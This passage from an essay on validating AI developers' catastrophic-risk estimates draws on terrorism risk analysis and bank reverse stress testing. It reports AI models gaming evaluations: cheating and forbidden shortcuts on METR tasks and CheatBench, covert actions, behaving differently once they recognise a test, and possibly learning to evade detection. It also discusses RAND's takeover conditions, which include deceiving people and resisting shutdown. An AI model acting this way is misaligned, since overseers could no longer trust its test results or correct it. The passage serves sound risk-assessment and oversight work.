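Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. The invented claim has nearly the same form, with 2 attempts a year as the threat, 0.0005 as the vulnerability, and the SB 53 threshold as the fixed consequence.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between a terrorist and an earthquake. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of the risk.

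Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can change their plans in response to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He then chooses the middle one, so the attacks ranked highest have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure which attack would work, might rely on the experts' judgement and try the one they thought most likely to succeed. The ranking would then prove correct even if it had been generated at random.

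A validator needs to know an attacker's chance of success at each step. But if a developer included those figures in the risk assessment summary it has to publish, it would show attackers where it thinks it is weakest. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, which would give different audiences different amounts of detail.

Secrecy does not remove the difficulty, because an attacker can also choose when to act. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success in nine weeks out of ten and a 30% chance in the tenth, perhaps because of a faulty update. The average is 7.5%, but an attacker who can recognise the bad week and wait for it has a 30% chance, four times the average. Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability understates the risk because the attacks come when vulnerability is high.

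Brown and Cox also showed that good historical data can point the defender in the wrong direction. In their invented record, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so hardening the defences against A looks sensible. But most of the A attacks were the work of elite attackers, and nearly all the B attacks were the work of ordinary ones:

| | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
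| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. If the defender hardens A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers who knew B was easier had nearly always chosen A. Perhaps A was cheaper or did more damage. If so, some might not switch.

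In a letter answering the article, Ezell and Andrew Collins objected that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample cannot show how often the formula goes wrong in practice.

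They had less support for their claim that experts' forecasts of what adversaries will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They relied on Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, but forecasting tournaments that Tetlock later helped to run found people who did much better than chance. Their reply gave stronger evidence from a US military system for predicting international crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Its evaluators found that they could nearly reach these targets with a naive model that relied mainly on what had happened in the previous period. Such a model scores well because most things stay the same, but it misses every new conflict.

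### Two routes to the same harm

The second step of the invented claim can show how large the error from switching might be. Suppose that attackers can get through this step by route A, which works 10% of the time, or by route B, which works 6% of the time, and that 80% of attempts have used route A. The risk per attempt is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.092

which is close to the developer's figure of 0.1. The developer now improves its safeguards on route A, so that only 2% of attempts there succeed. If attackers go on choosing as before, the risk per attempt falls to

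0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.028

If they all move to route B, it falls only to 0.06, a reduction of 35% instead of the 70% the developer would announce. With the other factors unchanged, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.0006 instead of the 0.00028 the developer had calculated.

Complete switching is an extreme assumption. In this example, 20% of attempts used route B even though A worked better, so some attackers must have lacked the knowledge or means to use A, and others may be unable to use B. If half of those using route A switched to B, the risk per attempt would be 0.044.

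The number of attempts may also change. If the stronger safeguards deterred half of all attackers, the yearly risk would be 0.0003 even after the rest switched to B, almost exactly what the static calculation predicted. If failed attackers tried again and the number of attempts doubled, the risk would be 0.0012, higher than before the improvement. A validator should therefore ask the developer to state how it expects attackers to respond to each change in the safeguards. Pooled records of near misses could test that prediction within months if they included the route each attacker took.

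### Game models and worst cases

Game theory replaces fixed attack probabilities with a description of how the attacker chooses. The analyst specifies what each side wants, what it can do and what it knows, then looks for the defence that does best after the attacker responds to it.

In the two-route example, suppose the effort that took eight percentage points off route A could instead have taken six off A and two off B, leaving both at 4%. Against attackers who switch freely, splitting the effort this way is better, because the risk per attempt is 4%, compared with 6% when all the effort goes to A. The static calculation favors concentrating on A, because it puts the risk at 2.8% for that option and 4% for the split. In a game model, pushing A below 6% while B remains at 6% achieves nothing against such attackers.

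The answer is only as good as the description of the attacker. Another example from Brown and Cox's first article shows how much it can depend on what the attacker is able to find out. An attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker may be able to research a plan beforehand and learn whether it would work. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

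| Defence | Attacker can research neither plan | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can do no research, he will choose B, and the defender should concentrate on B. If he can research both plans, the defender should protect both. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who does not know which case applies choose the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here is protecting both. Compared with concentrating on B, that leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can do no research, and nearly 200,000 fewer if he can research both plans.

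They also suggest that a well-informed attacker may be less of a threat, because he gives up when he learns that neither plan will work. Attacks become less frequent, but by their own figures the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because he never tries a plan that will fail.

A worst-case estimate does not require a probability for each of the attacker's choices, but it does require a list of the available routes and a limit on the attacker's abilities. Without that limit, the worst case is always that the attack succeeds. The estimate also measures something different from the invented claim. "At most 6% of attempts will get through this step" describes the safeguards, and turning it into a yearly chance of catastrophe requires an estimate of how many people will try. A developer could reasonably publish one figure for attackers who behave as before and another for attackers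 who take the best known route, since the gap shows how much the estimate depends on attackers not adapting.

### AI models that respond to a test

An AI system can be the source of the danger. SB 53 covers an AI model that evades its developer's control, and the agents that entered real computer systems in 2026 did so without authorisation. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not allow for an AI system acting as an attacker.

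This creates a problem that credit data do not have. A company may make its accounts look better before it applies for a loan, but a missed payment is recorded as missed whether or not the company knows it is being watched. Much of a developer's evidence about its AI model comes from tests, and AI models can increasingly tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

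In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop AI models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information relevant to a task. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But after the training, the models' written reasoning mentioned more often that they were being tested. Covert actions also became rarer when awareness of the test increased and more common when it decreased. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

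The problem has grown since then. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A test can therefore become less informative without anybody changing it, much as old loss data do when a risk changes over time.

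A validator can't assume that AI models always behave better when they recognise a test, or that test results are therefore too optimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six of OpenAI's models made the safe choice in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six made it less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

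The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. Its purpose was to see whether they would respect warnings. Infobae reports that attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model's reasoning identified this purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when the model thought the test was checking whether it would resist malicious instructions planted in its material. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate. They matched test cases with real ones only approximately, and all six models came from one developer.

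A small experiment on models from another developer, Anthropic, gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying it belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice did it in a couple of days and described it as very tentative. The added sentence hinted at what the benchmark was measuring, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about purpose.

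These results mean that a validator cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed percentage to the measured risk, because the measurement may be too high or too low, by an amount that varies between AI models and between tests.

### Three time horizons for one AI model

Cheating causes a related problem for tests of what an AI model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods to get a better result.

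| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same attempts, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the AI model could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

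It is not obvious how a risk estimate should score cheating. A shortcut that exploits a fault in the test environment may be harmless, because a real target may not have that fault. But finding unintended ways to reach a goal is a skill that makes an attacker dangerous. Suppose that experts give the third step of the invented claim a probability of 0.1 for an AI model with an 11-hour horizon, 0.2 for one with a 71-hour horizon and 0.4 for one above 270 hours. The yearly risk would then be 0.001, 0.002 or 0.004, depending only on how the evaluator scored the cheating.

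METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a form of benchmarking, but it would be least reliable for an AI model that had broken from the trend. METR was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

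The adjustment also differs between AI models. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Two developers could report the same capability score even if one score owed much more to cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

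### What a clean test result can support

Suppose the developer puts its AI model through 3,000 realistic tasks and finds no dangerous action. The formula for a record with no events gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% per task. That bound applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests. Infobae reports that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. If the developer's model recognised 83.7% of the 3,000 tasks as tests and a validator excluded those, the bound on the remaining 489 would be 0.6%. If it recognised all of them, no tasks would remain from which to calculate a bound.

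Setting aside every test that a model recognises is probably too strict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. OpenAI also found that models that scored better on its test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But a model may distinguish a test from real use without mentioning it in its written reasoning, in which case some of the 489 remaining tests should also have been set aside.

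Test results are also better evidence that an AI model can do a dangerous task than that it can't. A model that completes the task legitimately has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have performed below its ability because of something about the test. A developer can therefore be much more confident in using evaluations to show that its estimate for a step in its risk model is too low than to show that the estimate is high enough.

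METR's report contains a less obvious version of this problem. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more concerned if future AI models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A sharp fall in recorded misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it evades detection. If the records would look equally clean in either case, a validator needs other evidence, such as from access to the developer's training and monitoring systems.

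Some methods can partly restore the usefulness of tests that AI models have learned to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular test, so that a validator can give more weight to tests that models find hard to tell from real use. Developers can compare tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, although rare failures may take a long time to appear in those records. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can sometimes alter them so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Outside validators rarely have that access.

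*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. In a comparable situation at a bank, the 2011 guidance would call for compensating controls.

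## Reverse stress tests, which start from the catastrophe

An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so a validator may learn little about the danger from clean results. The validator can instead assume that the catastrophe has happened and work out what must have gone wrong, which banks call a reverse stress test.

A reverse stress test starts by assuming that a bank has failed, then looks for scenarios that could have caused the failure. In an ordinary stress test, the bank picks a scenario and calculates its losses. It might assume that unemployment rises by four percentage points and house prices fall by a quarter, then calculate how many borrowers would default and how much capital it would have left. If the bank survives, it learns that this particular recession would not ruin it, but not which scenarios would.

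### The rule British regulators wrote after 2008

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised the country's banks, began requiring reverse stress tests after the financial crisis. Hamilton (2010), in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*, reported that firms had 12 months to add them to the stress tests they already ran. The FSA wanted the reverse tests mainly to improve firms' planning and risk management, not to determine how much capital a firm should hold.

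The rule appears under the title *Reverse stress testing* in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which has since taken over bank supervision. It told banks, insurers and large investment firms to test their business plans "to failure". A firm had to identify a range of circumstances that would make its plan unviable and assess how likely they were. If the risk of failure was higher than the firm was willing to accept, it had to address that risk, allowing for how much time it would have to react. Senior management had to approve the results at least once a year. The FSA also expected firms to consider what would happen if a major trading partner collapsed.

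The FSA defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business. That could happen well before the firm's own money ran out, if other firms refused to trade with it or its shareholders refused to put in new money. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, needed emergency support in September 2007 because investors had stopped lending to it, although its capital still met the regulatory minimum. A test that checked only whether losses would use up its capital would have missed the danger.

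The PRA has kept both the requirement and this definition in its current guidance, *Reverse stress testing* (2023). The European Banking Authority (EBA) set out much the same procedure in its *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018), in which banks choose the outcome, look for circumstances that would cause it, judge how likely those circumstances are, and act on the weaknesses they find. Neither regulator prescribed a formula for the likelihood.

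### What 110 banks imagined in 2026

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked 110 of them each to devise a scenario in which a geopolitical event reduced the bank's CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio is the bank's best-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would see a fall of that size if it lost about €3 billion.

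This is a serious loss, but most banks would survive it. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), national banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points. The ECB therefore considered three points conservative but not excessive. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

The banks' scenarios most often began with military conflicts, broken supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability or cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East, with the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine or tension around Taiwan. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, which need not be the most likely one, and the published results include no probabilities.

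Most of the damage came through ordinary lending. Borrowers defaulted, especially in industries exposed to trade and energy, or falling interest rates reduced what the bank earned on its loans. Outside the capital calculation, 86 banks listed cyberattacks among the disruptions they would expect, and 57 put them first.

The ECB found that some banks had to assume much larger shocks than others to lose the same three points. A bank that needs a statistically implausible shock may be very safe, or its risk model may respond too weakly to bad news, and the size of the shock alone is not enough to tell which. The ECB also found obvious faults in some risk models, such as loan losses that fell when they should have risen.

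### The most plausible way to fail

When a bank can write its loss as a formula, it can calculate which scenario to worry about. Suppose a bank has $15 billion of capital and its loss, in billions of dollars, is

3x + 4y

where x is the fall in house prices and y is the rise in unemployment, each counted in standard deviations from normal conditions. The bank fails if the loss reaches 15.

Many combinations would do it. House prices could fall by 5 standard deviations while unemployment stayed normal, or unemployment could rise by 3.75 while house prices held. To find the most plausible combination, the bank needs a measure of how far each one lies from normal conditions, the point (0, 0). If x and y are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the probability density at any point is proportional to

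e^(−(x² + y²)/2)

The density depends only on the distance √(x² + y²), so the most plausible failure is the point on the line 3x + 4y = 15 closest to (0, 0). The shortest path from (0, 0) to the line meets it at a right angle, so x and y are in the ratio 3 to 4. Substituting x = 3k and y = 4k into the line's equation gives 25k = 15, so k = 0.6 and the scenario is (1.8, 2.4). This is √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3 standard deviations from normal.

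Neither shock is extreme on its own. A manager who considered only a housing crash would have chosen the scenario (5, 0), where the density is about 3,000 times lower.

With the same figures, the loss has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A loss of 15 is therefore 3 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of a loss at least that large is 0.00135. This is the chance of all the combinations on or beyond the line taken together, since any single combination has a probability of zero.

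House prices and unemployment are not independent in practice. If their correlation is 0.5, the distance becomes

√[(x² − 2 × 0.5 × xy + y²) / (1 − 0.5²)]

and the standard deviation of the loss rises to √(9 + 16 + 12), about 6.08. The nearest failure is now 15/6.08 = 2.47 standard deviations away, and its tail probability is about 0.007, five times as high. The scenario itself hardly changes. It moves from (1.8, 2.4) to about (2.0, 2.2).

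Something similar happens if extreme values are more common than a bell curve implies. If the factors follow a joint t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and are uncorrelated with the same standard deviations as before, the nearest scenario is still (1.8, 2.4), but the probability of failure is 0.0066. A bank can therefore be quite wrong about how likely it is to fail and still be right about which combination of events to prepare for, as long as it knows roughly how much it would lose from each. Real portfolios are messier, because losses rarely rise in a straight line and there may be several unrelated routes to failure at similar distances.

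### RAND starts from extinction

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study in May 2025 that works backwards in much the same way. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count catastrophes that left survivors who could rebuild.

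The RAND team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because even the world's entire stock of more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave some people alive. They could not rule out extinction by disease, though an illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 survivors. A few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so an attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that heating the planet with very potent industrial gases was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unsure how AI would help bring this about.

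The study's most useful product is a list of what an AI system would need in every scenario:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system lacking any one of these conditions would fail. They did not multiply the conditions' probabilities to get an overall estimate, and they doubted that the usual forecasts, often between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers.

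Unlike a forecast, a list of conditions can be checked against events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities overlap with RAND's conditions, and developers can test for some of them. The conditions are also less separate than they look, because developers are already trying to build AI that works with less supervision, which could bring several of them closer at once. Vermeer accepts that somebody might create an AI system that meets all four of RAND's conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

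The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that the study had considered only three methods and had given no reason why an advanced AI system would keep to them. More interestingly, it argued that the analysis should start from loss of control rather than extinction, because conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

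The FSA drew the same distinction when it said that a bank fails once the market loses confidence in it, well before its money runs out. A test that starts at the last stage of a collapse will produce a long and reassuring list of things that must go wrong, most of which may happen after anyone could intervene. The Observatory did not show that AI could take control, and it admitted that its scenario was speculative. One commenter replied that an AI system in control would still have only a limited set of tools for killing everyone. Even so, the choice of endpoint clearly changes the result of the test.

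The choice of threshold matters just as much at the lower end. According to the Observatory, RAND's full report treated two of its nuclear pathways as serious risks: AI deceiving the people who have authority over the weapons, and AI gaining unauthorised control of the systems. It did not count them as extinction threats because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. An analysis that started from SB 53's threshold would rank both near the top.

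Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's natural disaster plan. A validator can therefore use public rules to define the catastrophe that a reverse stress test starts from, instead of letting the developer choose it.

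### Tracing harm back to an AI system

RAND studied what AI in general would need to cause a catastrophe. A validator also needs a way to work back from a harm to one particular AI system. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research organisation, includes such a step in its version of probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes nuclear regulators' event trees. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) call this step bidirectional analysis in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors trace the chain of causes from both ends, working forward from an AI system's characteristics, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and backward from harm to society.

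Suppose an assessor starts with a billion-dollar loss from software failures and works backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before. One answer is that hundreds of companies lost their systems on the same day. Before that, something must have gone wrong at a supplier they all used, and before that, someone or something must have had permission to change the supplier's product without a second person checking the change. The assessor can then ask whether the AI system under review has that kind of permission anywhere. Someone working forward from a list of dangerous capabilities might never ask this, because permission to change a product is not a capability and capability tests would not measure it.

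CARMA's method then has assessors put the likelihood and severity of each risk into broad numerical bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind them. A workbook combines these into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because they thought precise probabilities couldn't be justified for events with hardly any data. The bands still depend on the assessors' judgement, so they need the same scrutiny as any probability elicited from experts.

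The bands may also be narrower than the assessors' uncertainty. In the sensitivity analysis of the invented claim, varying the fourth step alone over its plausible range moved the yearly risk across more than one band.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot divide a modern AI system into parts and combine the parts' failure rates, as they can with a power station's generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways nobody has mapped. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and advise assessors to leave ample room for risks that nobody has thought of.

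### Running the invented claim backwards

The invented claim has 2 serious attempts a year and four steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A reverse stress test of it starts from an event above the SB 53 threshold and is used to find which single safeguard's failure would raise the yearly risk of that event to, say, at least 1 in 100, ten times the published figure.

Suppose that access controls protect the first step, meaning everything the developer does to stop dangerous people from getting the AI model's help. The other barriers are outside the developer's control. Checks by other organisations make the second step hard, attackers' need for a skilled person makes the third hard, and the target's own defences limit the harm at the fourth. The figures below are invented:

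| What fails | What changes | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.001 |
| Other organisations' checks | Second step rises to 1 | 0.01 |
| The need for a skilled person | Third step rises to 1 | 0.01 |
| The target's defences | Fourth step rises to 1 | 0.01 |
| Access controls, if they affect only the first step | First step rises to 1 | 0.002 |
| Access controls, if they also limit help at later steps | First step rises to 1, second and third to 0.4 | 0.032 |

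Access controls may matter more than the developer's arithmetic suggests. In that arithmetic, removing them only doubles the risk, which makes them the least important barrier, and the sensitivity analysis gave the same impression. But an attacker who gets past them may also get fuller help for longer, with nobody closing the account partway through. If so, access controls limit three factors that the risk model treats separately, and their failure raises the risk 32-fold. If word also spread and the number of attempts rose from 2 to 6, the expected number of events would be 0.096 a year, or about one a decade.

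The developer can act on this without knowing how likely the access controls are to fail. It could add another system, built and run by different people, that monitors for dangerous use after access is granted, so that no single failure allows all three steps. The FSA had this kind of measure in mind when it told firms to mitigate the risks their tests revealed.

Working backwards also exposes a gap in the developer's risk model, which counts only serious attempts by people. SB 53 also covers some harms that nobody intended, such as those from an AI model that evades its developer's control. A validator could check all five of the developer's numbers carefully and still miss this route. If it carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total would be twice the published figure. The agents that got into real companies' systems in 2026 are a reason to take this route seriously.

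### Why a probability does not follow

The bank in the earlier example could go from its scenario to a probability because it had a measure of distance. The developer can imitate the calculation. For the yearly risk to reach 0.01, the product of the number of attempts and the three factors of 0.1 must be ten times higher than the developer thinks. If all four are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the most plausible way is for each estimate to be about 1.8 times too low, with 3.6 attempts a year and a chance of 0.18 at each step. As in the bank's case, a combination of moderate errors is more plausible than one large error.

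The chance that the claim is this badly wrong depends on how large an error is normal. If one standard deviation is an error of a factor of 2 in an estimate, the combination is 1.66 standard deviations away, and there is about a 5% chance that the true risk is at least ten times the published figure. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, the distance is 2.84 and the chance is about 0.2%, so the same scenario is about 20 times less likely. The bank can estimate its standard deviations from decades of house prices and unemployment, and the ECB could compare each bank's shocks with past ones. Nobody has a comparable record of how wrong estimates of AI misuse tend to be, and attackers who adapt would make an old record unreliable.

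The list of scenarios is also incomplete, which can cause a larger error than a wrong standard deviation. Suppose the bank overlooked a third factor, z, also independent and standard normal, and its true loss was 3x + 4y + 5z. The nearest failure would be (0.9, 1.2, 1.5), only 2.12 standard deviations from normal, and the probability would be 0.017 instead of 0.00135. Both factors the bank was watching would be less extreme than in the scenario it found. The RAND report raises a version of this problem, noting that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that each would have to achieve less than in the report's separate analyses.

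Some comparisons are possible without any probabilities. A scenario that needs two safeguards to fail cannot be more likely than one that needs only the first of them to fail. Engineers who study accidents use this to look for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that would cause the accident, but would not if any one failure were removed. A cut set with a single member is the most urgent finding, because that one failure is enough to cause the accident. In the invented claim, a failure of the access controls comes close to being such a cut set if the controls also hold back the second and third steps. But this method cannot rank scenarios that involve different safeguards, and one very reliable safeguard may be safer than three weak ones.

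For these reasons a reverse stress test cannot confirm the developer's 1 in 1,000 estimate. It can find a route to catastrophe that the risk model left out, or a single safeguard providing protection that should come from several, and either would justify sending the claim back to the developer. If it finds neither, the developer may be safe or may not have looked hard enough, as with a bank whose test finds that only an implausible shock would make it fail.

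### Comfortable scenarios

People who run stress tests usually have an interest in a reassuring result. In an ordinary test they would choose a mild scenario, but a reverse test starts from the bank's failure, so they would choose an extreme one. For example, a bank could report that it would fail only in a world war, which follows the instructions but gives its managers nothing to act on.

The ECB's results partly support this worry, although the optimistic assumptions came mostly after the banks had chosen their scenarios. Some banks assumed that their lending would keep growing through the crisis. Several expected almost no strain on their cash despite losing so much capital. In the banks' projections, the median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress, fell from 186% to 163% over a year, still well above the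 100% minimum. In past crises, losses and cash shortages have tended to come together.

The banks were also optimistic about how they would recover. Of the banks, 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends, 40% to sell loans or other assets, and 22% to raise new capital. The ECB thought that most of these plans looked reasonable for one bank acting alone, but that some would work much less well if many banks tried them at once.

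On the other hand, the common endpoint prevented some of the easier evasions. Every bank had to lose at least three points, and none could assume a new government rescue. The ECB also gave banks fairly little reason to distort their results. Weak analysis can count against a bank's governance and so raise its capital requirement, but the exercise does not change the separate capital guidance that the ECB gives each bank. The ECB judged that most banks had translated their scenarios into losses meaningfully, and it could identify the exceptions because 110 banks had answered the same question.

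No supervisor sets the endpoint for an AI developer, and there aren't a hundred other developers to compare it with. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but not to work backwards from a catastrophe. A developer could therefore choose human extinction as its endpoint, list RAND's four conditions and accurately report that its AI model does not meet them all. Causing 51 serious injuries, which can be enough to reach the statute's threshold, requires far less than causing extinction.

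An outside validator could fix the endpoint at the statutory threshold and ask a separate team to find an easier route to it than the one the developer reported. The team and the developer would not have to agree on any probability. If the developer's scenario needs the access controls, the monitoring and the target's defences all to fail, and the team's needs only the first two to fail, the developer cannot dismiss the team's scenario as less plausible.

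The team should examine the recovery plan in the same way. A developer may plan to withdraw its AI model as soon as it learns of an attack. That plan assumes that the developer will notice the attack in time and will still control every copy of the model.

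## Margins added for caution

A reverse stress test can reveal a route to catastrophe that the developer left out, but it doesn't show how far above 1 in 1,000 the published figure should be. Banks add a margin of conservatism to their best estimate to allow for its known weaknesses and for ordinary estimation error. Under EU law, the margin must be larger when a bank's data or methods are poorer.

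### How EU banks build the margin

The procedure comes from the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which apply to banks that estimate default rates with their own risk models. A bank first lists every weakness that could bias its estimate or make it less certain than the statistics suggest, including those its auditors and validators have found, and sorts them into two categories. Category A covers faults in the data or method, such as missing default dates, or records from other lenders whose customers may differ from the bank's own. Category B covers changes that make past data a poorer guide, such as looser lending standards, a new insolvency law, or a decision the bank has made whose effects are not yet in its records.

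The bank then corrects what it can. A correction may raise or lower the estimate, and the bank has to produce evidence that the result is more accurate, not merely safer. After making its corrections, the bank adds three margins to its best estimate. The margins for categories A and B cover weaknesses that the bank could not correct and uncertainty in the corrections it did make, and they can be zero. The margin for category C covers general estimation error, which is the amount by which an estimate from a limited sample is likely to miss even if nothing is wrong with the data. This margin must always be more than zero.

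Suppose a bank has 10,000 yearly records of small firms, and 2% of them show a default. It discovers that a computer fault hid some defaults for two years. With invented figures for A and B, the calculation might run like this:

| Step | Change (percentage points) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the records | | 2.00% |
| Correction for the hidden defaults | +0.20 | 2.20% (best estimate) |
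| A: doubt about how many defaults the fault hid | +0.10 | 2.30% |
| B: looser lending standards since last year | +0.15 | 2.45% |
| C: estimation error, at 90% confidence | +0.19 | 2.64% |

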